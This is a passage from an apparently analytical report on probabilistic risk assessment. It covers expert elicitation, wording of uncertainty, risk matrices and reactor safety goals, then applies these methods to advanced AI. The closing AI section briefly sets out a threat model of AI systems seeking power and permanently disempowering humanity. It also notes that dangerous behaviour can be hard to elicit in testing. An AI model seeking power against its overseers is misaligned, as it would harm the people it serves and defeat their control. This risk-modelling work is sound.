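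Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses and can instead report how probable they are. For example, the same batch of polio vaccine might go to children or to animals, and no single safety standard would suit both uses. If the scientist reports the probability that the batch is contaminated, each user can apply their own standard.

Jeffrey's reply is the best defense of PRA as a neutral activity, because analysts report probabilities and leave the decision to the regulator. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who states that a probability is 0.01 has to accept the hypothesis that 0.01 is the right figure. A strict Bayesian can answer that a person can hold a degree of belief without accepting a further hypothesis about it. That answer works for a single belief, but a reactor assessment contains thousands of inputs, and analysts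 have to treat many of them as settled because they can't carry every doubt through the calculation.

The 2018 guidelines tell integrators to leave out interpretations they consider indefensible rather than include them at a low weight to appear inclusive, partly because low-weight models can produce unintended results. Suppose the main model for a plant gives 0.00001 accidents per year, and a rival with a 1% chance of being right gives 0.01. Including the rival raises the mean from 0.00001 to 0.00011, so a regulator with a limit of 0.0001 would reject a plant it would otherwise have approved. Someone has to decide whether a 1% chance is low enough to count as indefensible, and it is hard to see how they could decide sensibly without considering what happens if they are wrong.

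Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument in 2000 to decisions made long before a scientist reaches a conclusion. In research on whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones showed tumors. Calling the borderline slides cancerous makes unnecessary regulation more likely, while calling them healthy makes a harmful chemical more likely to stay in use. Engineers face a similar decision when they classify a generator's slow start as a failure or a success. In the example plant, that choice changed the estimated accident frequency by a factor of two.

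In later work, Douglas distinguishes between using values *directly*, as a reason to accept a claim, and using them *indirectly*, to decide how much evidence the claim needs. Direct use is improper when a scientist is judging evidence, but indirect use is unavoidable. The 2018 guidelines include a good safeguard against direct use: they advise analysts to show early results only in relative terms, so that experts can't steer the hazard towards a level that an existing design can withstand. This safeguard doesn't help the team decide how unlikely a model must be before they drop it.

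The critic's claim therefore holds only for some choices. Many choices in a PRA, such as the number of simulation runs, hardly involve values. When a model is disputed, analysts can often avoid the value judgement by reporting the result with and without it.

### What the label conceals, and who answers for it

In a SSHAC report, the integrators have to document the data and models they considered, the reasons for each weight, and the models they rejected. Anyone with enough time and training can follow the argument and disagree with a particular step.

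Few officials have either, so many rely on a summary, a curve or a single number, and the word "consensus" is then misleading. Budnitz and colleagues warned that consensus in the ordinary sense is unlikely on these questions, and they did not count its absence as a failure. But an official who reads that a panel unanimously endorsed a distribution will probably conclude that the panelists agree about earthquakes, when they may have agreed only on how far their field disagrees. The summary of the Reactor Safety Study misled its readers in a similar way.

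SSHAC answers the critic most effectively on accountability. Its process names an integrator who must explain the result to other experts, reviewers and regulators. The committee expected a properly run study to stay stable for five to ten years unless important new information appeared, so a result that did not last that long without such information would count against the people who produced it. This is better than the older arrangement, in which an analyst could attribute the numbers to the experts and the experts could disown the combined curve. Some of the experts in the Livermore and EPRI studies did feel dissociated from the final results.

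But the integrator is less responsible for the distribution if it is supposed to represent other people's views. If the estimate turns out badly wrong, the integrator can say that it correctly described what the field believed at the time. That may be true, and it would be a fair defense for a pollster, but the regulator who approved the plant needed an estimate of the hazard itself.

A documented process and good review can give a distribution considerable authority. They are evidence that its authors looked at the relevant work, heard the objections and did not invent their weights to please a sponsor, but not that the 95th percentile is accurate. Good scores on seed questions can provide evidence of accuracy, but seldom for the extreme events that matter most to a regulator.

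The critic's argument shows that "expert consensus" is usually the wrong description of distributions built by analysts, but not that officials should ignore them. The phrase is accurate for Type 1 and Type 2 agreement, which is uncommon. Type 4 agreement can accurately be described as "the panel's agreed picture of views in the field", and most Level 3 studies as "the reviewed judgement of a team of specialists".

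### When not to combine experts

Some critics would avoid the problem by not combining experts' judgements into a single curve. David Keith, who works on climate and energy, argued in 1996 that analysts should often keep the judgements separate, mainly because the fraction of experts who hold a view is not the probability that it is correct. Ten geologists who learned the same theory from the same textbook do not provide ten independent pieces of evidence for it.

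The objection applies to SSHAC's treatment of outliers. If one specialist in a hundred holds a view, giving it a weight of 1/100 accurately describes the field. But an engineer who puts the resulting distribution into a PRA is using that weight as the probability that the view is true. Budnitz and colleagues could reply that public decisions should rest on the whole community's state of knowledge, and that regulators have no better source. That is a reasonable policy for a regulator deciding whose opinion should count, but it does not make the share of experts who hold a view equal to the probability that the view is true.

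Granger Morgan, an engineer who has run many elicitations, made a related recommendation in 2014. When experts disagree about how the world works, he suggests running the analysis separately for each expert to see whether the disagreement changes the answer. His early work on the health effects of air pollution used judgements from a group of atmospheric scientists and a group of health scientists. Keeping the judgements separate showed that most of the uncertainty in the results came from disagreement among the health scientists, which a government deciding which field to fund could not have learned from a single pooled curve.

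The same approach helps with the five earthquake experts. Pooling their results with equal weights gives a mean of 0.00021, so a regulator with a limit of 0.0001 rejects the plant. If the results are reported separately, the regulator can see that four fall below the limit and one above it, and can ask why. If the fifth expert applied western data to eastern rock, the regulator can ask for measurements that would settle whether this is justified. If all five results had fallen below the limit, the regulator could have approved the plant without anybody choosing weights.

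Keeping experts' results separate makes them harder to present and use. Ten disputed inputs with five experts each make almost 10 million combinations, so an analyst can't show them all. An official also knows less than an integrator about which expert has the better argument, and may respond to the disagreement by delaying or by choosing the answer they wanted. The Department of Energy faced a small version of this problem with the Livermore and EPRI studies. Its working group decided that neither mean curve should serve as the hazard curve for the department's design standard, and recommended using the most stable estimate with a correction factor based on both studies. That let the department proceed, but the factor was another expert judgement, and the group described it as an interim solution.

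An analyst can combine the judgements that hardly affect the decision and keep separate the few that could reverse it. For the five experts, the analyst might report the combined mean of 0.00021, name the integrator who chose equal weights, and add that the mean falls to 0.00001 without the fifth expert.

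## How uncertainty is presented to decision makers

Suppose the analyst of the two-generator plant has settled on a distribution for its accident frequency, with a median of 0.00001 per year and an error factor of 10. The official who has to approve the plant is more likely to see a number, a phrase or a colored square derived from the distribution than the distribution itself. The table shows the main options.

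| Format | The two-generator plant | Keeps | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number | Mean of 0.000027 per year | A figure to compare with a limit | The uncertainty |
| Range | 90% range of 0.000001 to 0.0001 per year | The width of the uncertainty | Which values are more likely, and how high the top 5% goes |
| Full curve | A probability for every range of frequencies | All the analyst's uncertainty about the frequency | The size of the harm |
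| Exceedance curves | How often losses reach each size, at several levels of confidence | Frequency and harm together | Which scenarios cause the harm |
| Likelihood word | "Exceptionally unlikely" | A rough order | All differences below 1% |
| Risk matrix | A cell marked "remote" and "catastrophic" | A quick ranking | Differences within a cell, and sometimes the right order |
| Likelihood and confidence | "Exceptionally unlikely, medium confidence" | The quality of the evidence | A rule for combining the two ratings |

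Even the richer formats are easy to misread. Someone who takes the middle of the range from 0.000001 to 0.0001 as the best estimate gets about 0.00005, five times the median. The peak of a curve can also mislead, because its position depends on the axis. The distribution peaks at the median on a logarithmic axis, but at about 0.0000014 on an ordinary one. That is a nineteenth of the mean, and a reader could easily mistake it for the expected frequency. A cumulative curve avoids this problem because the official can read off the confidence that the frequency is below any given limit.

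### What readers make of likelihood words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses words with fixed meanings to state how probable many of its findings are. "Likely" means a probability above 66%, "very likely" above 90% and "very unlikely" below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the words this way. They showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on the 2007 report and asked what probability the report's authors had in mind. One group saw only the sentences, and a second could also look up the IPCC's definitions at any time. A third group saw the IPCC's numerical range beside the word in every sentence, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

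When the text contained no numbers, 53% of the volunteers' best estimates fell outside the IPCC's ranges, compared with 41% when numbers were included. The estimates tended to err toward 50%. The median reading of "very unlikely" was 33% without numbers and 17% with them, and a quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Access to the definitions helped only a little. Each volunteer also gave the lowest and highest probabilities that the authors might have meant. For the four main terms, these ranges fit the guidelines 14% of the time when the definitions were available and 6% when they were not.

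The test may have caused part of the trouble with the "unlikely" words. To get enough examples, the researchers had reversed four of the report's sentences, and three became double negatives, such as a claim that cyclones are unlikely not to become more intense. But the pattern also appears without double negatives. In a later lottery-ticket experiment reported in *Words or Numbers?*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) asked 149 people what "exceptionally unlikely" meant. The IPCC defines it as a probability of less than 1%, but the median answer was 5% and the average was 10%.

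*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a larger study, which collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, the public read the statements as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Across the four terms, about 27% of estimates matched the IPCC's ranges when readers had the table of definitions, and about 40% did when the numbers appeared beside the words. Budescu told a science news site (Verma, Howgego and Padma) that some readers' opinions about the climate may have influenced their answers. Another remedy is to change the definitions to match ordinary usage. When the cut-off points were based on how Americans use the words, about 40% of estimates from British and Australian readers matched the definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's definitions.

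Many people now use language models to summarize reports, which may add to the misreading of likelihood words. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) found that models and people interpret the same likelihood words differently.

Describing a probability in words can also change people's decisions even when they interpret the words correctly. Bodenberger and Thommes gave 200 British participants lottery tickets that paid either 200 pence or nothing, and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell. Some learned that a win was "likely" and others that its probability was 75%. Participants who took "likely" to mean about 75% asked for 23 pence less than those who saw the number. However, only 51 people were in the group that saw numbers, and asking prices did not clearly differ for the rarest wins, whose probabilities are closest to accident frequencies. People who saw numbers still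 misjudged small probabilities. Both groups asked for about 75 pence for a ticket with a 1% chance of winning, which was worth 2 pence on average.

The IPCC scale is a larger problem for reactors because its lowest term covers every probability below 1%. A plant with 0.00001 accidents per year and one with 0.009 would both be "exceptionally unlikely" to have an accident this year, although the second plant's accident rate is 900 times as high. The terms also need a time period. Over 40 years, the second plant has a 30% chance of at least one accident, which the IPCC would call "unlikely".

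### Rating the evidence separately

The IPCC has a second scale for its *confidence* in a finding, from very low to very high. The rating depends on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and on how much experts agree. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of the field, calls uncertainty about a figure *direct* and uncertainty about the evidence behind it *indirect*.

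A confidence rating alongside the probability would be useful in a PRA. Most distributions cover only uncertain inputs, so the rating could warn the official of doubts about the models and the list of scenarios. However, *Combining probability with qualitative degree-of-certainty metrics in assessment* describes persistent confusion among both authors and readers of IPCC reports about how the two scales relate. An official who reads "exceptionally unlikely, low confidence" can't tell whether the analyst has already widened the distribution to allow for weak evidence. The official therefore doesn't know whether adding a safety margin would count the same doubt twice or whether omitting one would ignore it. The analyst could solve this by adding a sentence that states which doubts the distribution includes.

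### Does admitting uncertainty reduce trust?

Scientists and officials often worry that people will stop believing them if they admit to uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In the first, 1,122 people read a figure about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only the figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. Everyone then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

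| | Figure alone | With a range | With a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the figure | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the people who produced it | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The drops in trust with the sentence were statistically significant, but the differences between the range and the figure alone were not. In the four experiments combined, a range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations and a sentence lowered it by 0.55. A range had almost no effect on trust in the source. The fifth experiment took place on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers each saw one of three versions of an article about unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to a rate of 3.9% made readers see the rate as less certain, but did not measurably reduce their trust in it or in the statisticians.

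In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, and some also saw a range of 10% to 34%. The range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 points on a 7-point scale and had no significant effect on trust in its source. Describing the uncertainty in words, without numbers, lowered trust in the figure by 0.26 points and trust in its source by 0.12 points.

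These results are reassuring for anyone who wants to report uncertainty honestly, but in some of the studies trust may have held up because readers ignored the range. People should trust a figure less when its range is wide. Yet when van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, readers saw the figure as about equally uncertain. In a second study by Kerr and colleagues, with 2,309 people in Britain, participants who read a forecast of 591 COVID-19 deaths a day with a range of 371 to 1,081 rated it no more uncertain than those who saw 591 alone. Readers who ignore a range will not make better decisions because of it. All these ranges were also far narrower than the factor of 100 between the 5th and 95th percentiles for the two-generator plant, and the participants were members of the public, not officials deciding whether to approve a plant.

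Later work mostly agrees that the average effect on trust is small. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies, 23 of which reported no effect, and found none overall. The average may hide differences between audiences, because *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect depends on whether the evidence fits what people already believe. The effect also varies with the kind of uncertainty. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) reviewed 43 articles and found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility, by 0.09 standard deviations, while reporting that experts disagree lowered it by 0.12. An agency that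 wants to look credible therefore has a slight incentive to show only a pooled distribution when its experts disagree.

Hiding uncertainty may damage trust more than disclosing it if the estimate later changes. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a study in which people learned that a COVID-19 vaccine was less effective than a government representative had said. Their trust fell, but it fell less if the first message had mentioned uncertainty. Dries, McDowell and colleagues likewise found, in an 800-person experiment reported in *When evidence changes*, that stating uncertainty protects trust when a finding is later overturned. A regulator who expects to revise an estimate of accident frequency therefore has good reason to publish a range with the first estimate.

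### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with bands of probability along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each cell has a rating, usually a color from green to red. Organizations use these grids to assess risks ranging from those in office buildings to terrorism. People can fill them in quickly and without training in probability, which explains much of their appeal.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that they can rank risks in the wrong order. Take the simplest matrix, with probability and severity both on scales from 0 to 1 and each divided at 0.5. The rating is high if both values are above 0.5, low if both are below, and medium otherwise. Now compare two hazards:

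- Hazard A has a probability of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05. The expected loss is 0.035, and the matrix rates it medium.
- Hazard B has a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35. The expected loss is 0.14, and the matrix rates it low.

B is four times the larger risk but gets the lower rating. For both hazards, probability and severity add up to 0.75. If that is true of every hazard on an official's list, the matrix is wrong every time it gives two of them different ratings, so the official would do better ranking them at random. A low rating requires both values to lie between 0.25 and 0.5, so their product is at least 0.125. A medium rating requires one value above 0.5 and the other below 0.25, so their product is less than 0.125. No hazard can be rated high, because two values above 0.5 would add up to more than 1.

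Frequent accidents tend to be minor and disasters rare, and risk matrices perform worst when frequency and severity are related in this way. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats another of Cox's examples, in which a matrix from an American military standard ranks two fuel-leak hazards in the wrong order.

Cox also proved that no choice of colors can remove the difficulty. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post, explains the theorem for managers. The theorem starts from the modest condition that every hazard in a red cell should be a larger risk than every hazard in a green one. Suppose each axis has five equal bands, and the cell for the lowest probability and highest severity is red. A hazard in that cell with a probability of 0.001 and a severity of 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.0009.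 A hazard in the green cell in the bottom corner, with 0.15 for both, has an expected loss of 0.0225, or 25 times as much. The coloring therefore breaks the condition, as would any red cell in the lowest band of probability. A matrix that meets the condition can never show a very rare catastrophe as a top risk, however large the catastrophe is.

Hazard B is more severe than A and also has the larger expected loss, so rejecting expected loss as the standard does not justify ranking A above B. It is still a fair answer to the theorem. A defender could point out that Kaplan and Garrick rejected that standard too, and that people may reasonably want to mark rare catastrophes red.

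Matrices with logarithmic bands suit rare accidents better, but each cell is very wide. If one cell covers frequencies from 0.000001 to 0.0001 per year and losses from $1 billion to $10 billion, the expected losses inside it run from $1,000 to $1 million per year. An uncertain hazard may not fit in one cell. With an error factor of 100, the 90% range for the two-generator plant covers four powers of ten, so the analyst has to choose between the median and the mean before placing the plant on the grid, and the official sees only the resulting cell.

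### Safety goals and the use of means

Under the NRC's 1986 safety goals, an average person living near a nuclear plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1% of their risk of prompt death from all other accidents. Their risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no greater than 0.1% of their risk from all other causes. *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024), published by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, explains how these percentages translate into annual risks. Accidents killed about 1 in 2,000 Americans each year, so the first goal is 1 in 2 million per year. Cancer killed about 1 in 500, so the second is 1 in 500,000 per year.

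Calculating either figure for a plant requires a model of weather, population and evacuation. The NRC therefore uses two substitutes that depend only on the plant: 0.0001 per reactor-year for core damage, and 0.00001 for a large release of radioactive material before people nearby can leave. These are guidelines, not legal limits. The NRC's *RG 1.174, Rev. 3* applies them when owners want to change an approved plant. The agency regards an increase in core-damage frequency of less than 0.000001 per year as very small. It will consider an increase of up to 0.00001 if the plant's total stays below 0.0001, and it normally rejects anything larger.

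The NRC uses means for comparison with these guidelines, even though its own public guide states that PRA results can't be reduced to a single number. The mean is practical because it gives the chance of an accident in the coming year, and analysts can add the means of different accident sequences. It doesn't account for scenarios missing from the trees, so the NRC does not base its decision on the calculation alone. Owners must also show that a change preserves defense in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection, and they can't rely only on a PRA to show this.

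A regulator could instead require a high percentile, such as the 95th, to lie below the limit. This rule is easy to explain, since it means the analyst must be 95% confident that the plant meets the standard. However, it ignores how high the accident rate could be in the other 5% of cases. If an analyst gives a 96% probability to a rate of 0.00001 accidents per year and a 4% probability to a rate of 0.1, the 95th percentile is 0.00001 and the plant passes, even though the mean is 0.004, forty times the limit.

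In a cost-benefit test, the official compares the cost of a safety measure with the mean loss it would prevent, instead of applying a fixed limit. The answer again depends on the mean, and on the value placed on lives and land.

### Two designs with the same median

Suppose two companies each propose a plant, and the regulator's limit is 0.0001 accidents per year. Both designs have a median accident frequency of 0.00001 per year. The first design is familiar and has an error factor of 10, while the second is novel and has an error factor of 100. An accident at either plant would cost $10 billion. The means follow from the lognormal formula given earlier.

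| | Familiar design | Novel design |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.00001, passes | 0.00001, passes |
| Mean | 0.000027, passes | 0.0005, fails |
| 95th percentile | 0.0001, at the limit | 0.001, fails |
| Confidence that the frequency is below the limit | 95% | 79% |
| Expected loss per year | $266,000 | $5 million |

An official who compared the medians would see no difference in safety, and would choose the novel plant if it were $1 million a year cheaper to run. But comparing the means would show that the plant is almost $4 million a year more expensive once the expected loss is included, and that it fails the safety test by a factor of five.

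The company behind the novel design could object that the regulator is rejecting it for being unfamiliar, since the best guess for both plants is the same. The objection has some force, because nearly all of the novel design's mean comes from the top 5% of its distribution, where the analyst had the least evidence. The company therefore also learns from the rejection that it should collect evidence about these high frequencies. If tests ruled out frequencies above 0.001 per year and left the rest of the distribution unchanged, the mean would fall to about 0.000066 and the plant would pass.

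The rule also rewards overconfidence, which is more troubling. With this median, the mean reaches the limit at an error factor of about 34. A design would be rejected if an analyst honestly reported an error factor of 100, but approved if a less careful analyst reported 30. Many experts give ranges that are too narrow even when they have nothing to gain, and here a company's money is at stake. A regulator who uses means should have someone other than the applicant review the error factor, and should ask directly whether the evidence supports a figure below 34.

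### Choosing an option that works under several models

All these rules need a single distribution. When analysts can't agree on weights for rival models, an official can look for an option that does acceptably under each of them. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed one version of this approach, called robust decision making. Analysts test each option against many possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and then try to improve it.

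This report earlier described three rival models of the two-generator plant: the generators fail independently, 10% of their failures are shared, or they fail independently except in a flood, which disables both 0.0002 times per year. The owner could leave the plant alone, add a third identical generator in the same room, or replace one generator with a different make on higher ground. The figures in the table are based on two assumptions: using a different make halves the proportion of shared failures, and a flood can't reach the higher ground.

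| Accidents per year | Independent failures | Shared failures | Flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.00001 | 0.00011 | 0.00021 |
| Third identical generator | 0.0000001 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| Different make on higher ground | 0.00001 | 0.00006 | 0.000012 |

If failures are independent, the third generator is by far the best choice, and moving one generator achieves nothing. But moving one is the only option that keeps the plant clearly below 0.0001 under all three models, and the official can choose it without deciding how likely each model is.

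The method still requires judgement, because someone has to draw up the list of models. If even one far-fetched model on the list has every option failing, the official is left with nothing to choose. Dropping that model as too unlikely amounts to giving it a weight of zero. Robust methods help most when a cheap option protects against several plausible mistakes, as it might here, and least when every safe option is expensive.

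### One result, stated in two ways

The five earthquake specialists from the previous section are a good test of how to word a result. With equal weights, their mean was 0.00021 plant-wrecking earthquakes per year, so a press officer might write:

> Experts estimate that an earthquake will wreck the plant about once in 5,000 years.

None of the five believes this. Four think such an earthquake is about 20 times rarer, and the fifth thinks it is about five times more common. The wording does not convey doubt either. In an experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, people who read that unemployment had fallen by "an estimated 116,000" considered the figure as certain as did people who read it without the word "estimated".

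A fuller statement, with invented names and details, could read:

> Reed and Novak, consultants to the plant's owner, asked five earthquake specialists how often shaking at the site will exceed what the plant was built to withstand. Four answered about 0.00001 times per year (once in 100,000 years) and one answered 0.001 (once in 1,000 years). Reed and Novak chose the specialists and gave their answers equal weight. The mean is 0.00021 per year, above the regulator's limit of 0.0001. Without the fifth specialist it is 0.00001, below the limit. The fifth specialist relied on earthquake data from the western United States, and the other four doubt that it applies here. The calculation assumes the plant meets its design standard. It leaves out weaker earthquakes that damage the plant through fires or floods.

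The official now knows who made the estimate and who paid for it, what question the specialists answered, and that the decision depends on one disputed set of data. The statement also follows most of the advice that Budescu and colleagues drew from their experiment, which was to define the event precisely, name the sources of uncertainty, put numbers beside any likelihood words, and match the width of a range to the evidence. No experiment described here tested a statement this long, and the small penalty for reporting disagreement might apply to it.

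A detailed presentation of uncertainty is long, and a busy official may read only the first line. That line can still be accurate: "Two consultants estimate 0.0002 per year, based on five specialists who disagree and gave answers from 0.00001 to 0.001."

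## Risk models for advanced AI

Nuclear regulators compare a reactor's calculated accident frequency with a known limit. Developers of the most advanced AI systems also face official demands to assess catastrophic risks, but they have no numerical limit or agreed method. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on its signatories to model and estimate systemic risks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers to define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk and to publish their assessments.

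Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that the Code asks for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that specialists don't agree on what they are. By their summary, SB 53 covers risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. This threshold specifies the size of the harm but not how often it may occur. Aviation rules specify both. According to Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, US rules require that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours, or once in about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

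### The assumptions that AI strains

PRA works best when analysts can list a system's possible failures in advance, divide the system into parts, rely on those parts to keep behaving as they do now, and estimate failure rates from past failures. The table compares the two-generator plant with a general-purpose AI system.

| Assumption | Two-generator plant | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Failures can be listed | Failed starts, shared faults, floods | Users find new applications, and the system may reach its goals in ways its designers did not foresee |
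| Parts are separable | Each generator has its own failure probability | A neural network has no obvious parts with measurable failure rates |
| Behavior is stable | It changes slowly, through wear and maintenance | It changes with retraining, new releases and new tools |
| There is a failure record | 10 failures in 1,000 starts | No catastrophes to count, and few well-documented near misses |

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) compares assessing AI risk to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Tests of an AI system are less informative than tests of a generator because they can only show the minimum the system is able to do. If testers fail to elicit a dangerous behavior, they may not have tried the right approach.

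Risk assessments for AI and for reactors differ partly in degree. The Reactor Safety Study underestimated the risk of fires, and new reactor designs have no failure record either. But reactor analysts could at least count pump failures. Replacing one pump also did not change how all the other parts behaved, whereas a new release of an AI model can change every input to its risk assessment at once.

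### Attackers who adapt

Many of the most feared uses of AI involve attackers, who might deliberately strike when a backup is out of service, whereas a generator's failure is not timed to coincide with the loss of another generator.

In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security used probabilistic risk assessment to rank the dangers of 28 biological agents. Its event trees assigned fixed, expert-supplied probabilities to terrorists' decisions, such as which agent to use, much as they would to the failure of a valve. In *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008), a National Research Council committee objected because terrorists pursue goals and change their plans when defenses change. It wanted models that work out attackers' choices from their goals, and it advised the department not to rely on the assessment in its existing form.

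Suppose experts estimate a 90% chance that attackers would choose agent A, which would kill 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that they would choose agent B, which would kill 900. The expected number of deaths per attack is 990. A vaccine that cut deaths from A to 100 would lower the expected number to 180 if the probabilities stayed fixed. But attackers who hear about the vaccine will switch to B and kill 900 people, so the vaccine will prevent only 90 expected deaths per attack instead of 810.

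Real attackers know less than this and can't always switch. Fixed probabilities may be good enough for estimating the risk over a short period in which defenses hardly change, but they are a poor guide to which defense to buy. Jackson and colleagues say most current risk models for AI have the same weakness, because they describe one likely route of attack against one assumed set of defenses. Analysts could add the defenders' and attackers' reactions to each other, but this would require many more uncertain inputs. Alternatively, they could keep the models simple and revise them often.

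### Carlsmith's chain of premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), an early and influential estimate for AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. He used no trees or simulations.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building AI that can plan strategically and act on its plans becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
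| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Avoiding unintended power-seeking is much harder than building systems that seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

Carlsmith first estimated the risk at about 5% and later raised it to more than 10%. Small changes to the probabilities of the premises have a large combined effect. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises the original estimate to 12%, and subtracting ten points from each lowers it to 2%.

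Chains like this tend to produce low numbers. Someone who gives each of six premises a cautious 70% ends up at 12%, whatever the subject. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. They argue that people don't raise their confidence in the later premises enough when they assume the earlier ones are true, and that people leave out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith knew of the problem. The usual remedy is to estimate the final probability directly as well, and to investigate any large gap between the two answers. The chain's main advantage is that two people who disagree about the total can use it to find the premise on which they differ, but the 5% it produces is still one person's belief.

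### PRA for AI

Wisakanto and colleagues designed their framework, PRA for AI, to keep assessors from examining only widely discussed dangers. It starts with a list of an AI system's *aspects* in four categories: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (the access and tools that let it act) and the areas of life in which it could do harm. Assessors ask how each aspect, alone or with others, could contribute to harm. They consider incompetence as well as competence, because an AI that runs part of a power grid could cause a blackout by misreading a sensor or by skilfully helping a saboteur.

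Assessors then trace pathways forward and backward, and the two searches can turn up different scenarios. Working forward, as in an event tree, they might start with a system that can write software and has access to a hospital's computers, and ask what could follow. Working backward, as in a fault tree, they might start with a hospital that has lost its patient records and ask what abilities, knowledge and access an AI would need to cause this.

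The framework does not ask for exact probabilities. Assessors place the likelihood and severity of each scenario in broad bands, typically a factor of ten wide, and record their evidence and assumptions. Murray and colleagues describe the result as a ten-level risk matrix, with severity running from marginal to globally catastrophic, and give the suggested formula for likelihood:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

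A workbook combines the bands into a report card for the whole system.

When there is almost no data, broad bands reflect the uncertainty better than a figure such as 3.7%, but multiplying them widens the range. If an assessor puts the first factor between 0.1 and 1, the second between 0.01 and 0.1, and the third between 0.001 and 0.01, the product could be anywhere from one in a million to one in a thousand, which spans three of the tenfold bands. The assessor must use judgement to choose one, and readers of the report card see only that choice unless they look up the notes behind it. Like other risk matrices, the report card can also hide differences within a band.

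Murray and colleagues consider the framework systematic but warn that its thorough coverage could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

### From benchmark scores to annual losses

Murray and colleagues quantify every part of a few scenarios. Their method has six steps: choose the scenarios, build a model of each, estimate the risk without AI, choose measures of what an AI can do, estimate how those abilities change the risk, and combine the results. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack, narrowed down from hundreds of possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack.

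Each model multiplies four risk factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. For one kind of organized ransomware group that attacks small and medium companies, the estimate without AI is

10 groups × 200 attempts per year × 6.4% × $0.8 million = $102 million per year

Much of this depends on judgement. Murray and colleagues estimated the number of attempts per year in three ways. They got 150 from the working time of a ten-person group, 350 from records of past successes, and 400 from the income a group would need to stay together. They settled on 200, with a 90% range of 75 to 500.

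Murray and colleagues then estimated the effect of AI from its scores on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, which are sets of computer-security tasks ranked by difficulty. For each risk factor, experts considered five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they estimated the value the factor would take if attackers had full access to an AI that could reliably solve that task but nothing harder. They gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. After a discussion, they answered again. Even one scenario required 50 sets of answers from each expert in each round. Nine of the 43 specialists whom the researchers approached took part.

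These nine covered only the ransomware scenario above. For the other eight scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced estimates by answering as five imaginary security specialists. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

The software fits a beta distribution to each probability. For quantities such as the number of attempts it fits a PERT distribution, which is a beta distribution stretched between a minimum and a maximum. Its mean is

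(minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) ÷ 6

With a minimum of 75, a most likely value of 200 and a maximum of 500, the mean is 229. Murray and colleagues chose these shapes partly because they exclude impossible values. But the shapes also exclude everything above the fitted maximum, so the model assigns zero probability to any attack that would cost more than that.

A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the factors. Each run picks one expert at random and draws every factor from that expert's distributions. This amounts to averaging the experts' overall distributions with equal weights.

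### What the cyber models produced

The table gives results for the ransomware scenario, using the simulated experts. Ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

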